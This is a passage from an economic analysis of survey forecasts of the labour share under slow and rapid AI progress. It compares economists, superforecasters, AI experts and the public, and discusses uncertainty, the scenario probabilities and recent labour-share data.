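Nearly everyone expected the labour share to fall, and every group expected a larger fall if AI advanced faster. Superforecasters' answers were close to economists'. The public expected the smallest fall by 2050, to 53 per cent.

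A straight line between these medians for 2030 and 2050 puts economists' expected labour share at roughly 53.2 per cent in 2035, 2.3 points below the baseline. The same method gives about 54.2 per cent with slow AI progress, so economists attribute roughly 1 point of the fall to AI progress beyond the slow case. That is three times Acemoglu's published estimate and about half of the figure for full takeover. Subtracting one median from another is crude, and the 1 point probably understates the whole effect economists expect from AI, because even the slow case includes some AI progress.

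Forecasts of the labour share vary more in scenarios where AI advances faster. The middle half of economists' forecasts spans 0.8 percentage points for 2030 in the slow scenario and 8.5 points for 2050 in the rapid one. Among AI experts, the range for 2050 in the rapid scenario is 18 points, and the bottom of that range is a labour share of 30 per cent. Experts would therefore disagree more about the labour share than they do now if they knew that AI would advance rapidly.

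Karger and colleagues find the same for other outcomes. Among economists and AI experts together, whether AI progress is rapid or slower accounts for no more than about 5 per cent of the total uncertainty in forecasts of growth, employment, household income and wealth inequality. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) instead attributes the gap between published growth projections to a disagreement about AGI, which AI researchers expect and most economists do not.

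Both may be right, because published projections come from people who assume very different technologies, while the survey gave everyone the same scenarios. The 5 per cent is also partly a result of the design. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of only 14 per cent, and a scenario they think unlikely cannot add much to their overall uncertainty. The researchers left the labour share out of this part of the analysis because they had asked only for a single best guess of it.

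The 14 per cent probability given to rapid AI progress may be too low, since past forecasts have tended to underestimate AI's abilities. In a separate panel that answered similar questions in February 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 per cent probability, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey. But weighting the economists' 2050 answers by the later panel's probabilities lowers the forecast labour share only from 50 per cent to about 49.5. It would fall close to 45 per cent only if rapid progress were treated as nearly certain.

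The economists expect modest effects for reasons that have more to do with firms than with AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they point to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, and to shortages of energy and chips. Some expect spending to move from labour to computing and data centres before productivity improves. If they are right, the labour share could fall early in the decade with little growth in return.

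The labour share was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, already below what three-quarters of the economists in the survey expected for 2030 and close to their forecast for rapid AI progress. But oil prices and slow-moving wages explain much of this year's drop, and later revisions may change the level again. Over four or five years, ordinary movements in prices and profits can shift the share by as much as economists expect AI to shift it in ten. Even a correct forecast for 2030 will therefore not show that the forecaster was right about AI, since a fall to 52 per cent, for example, could be caused by oil prices.
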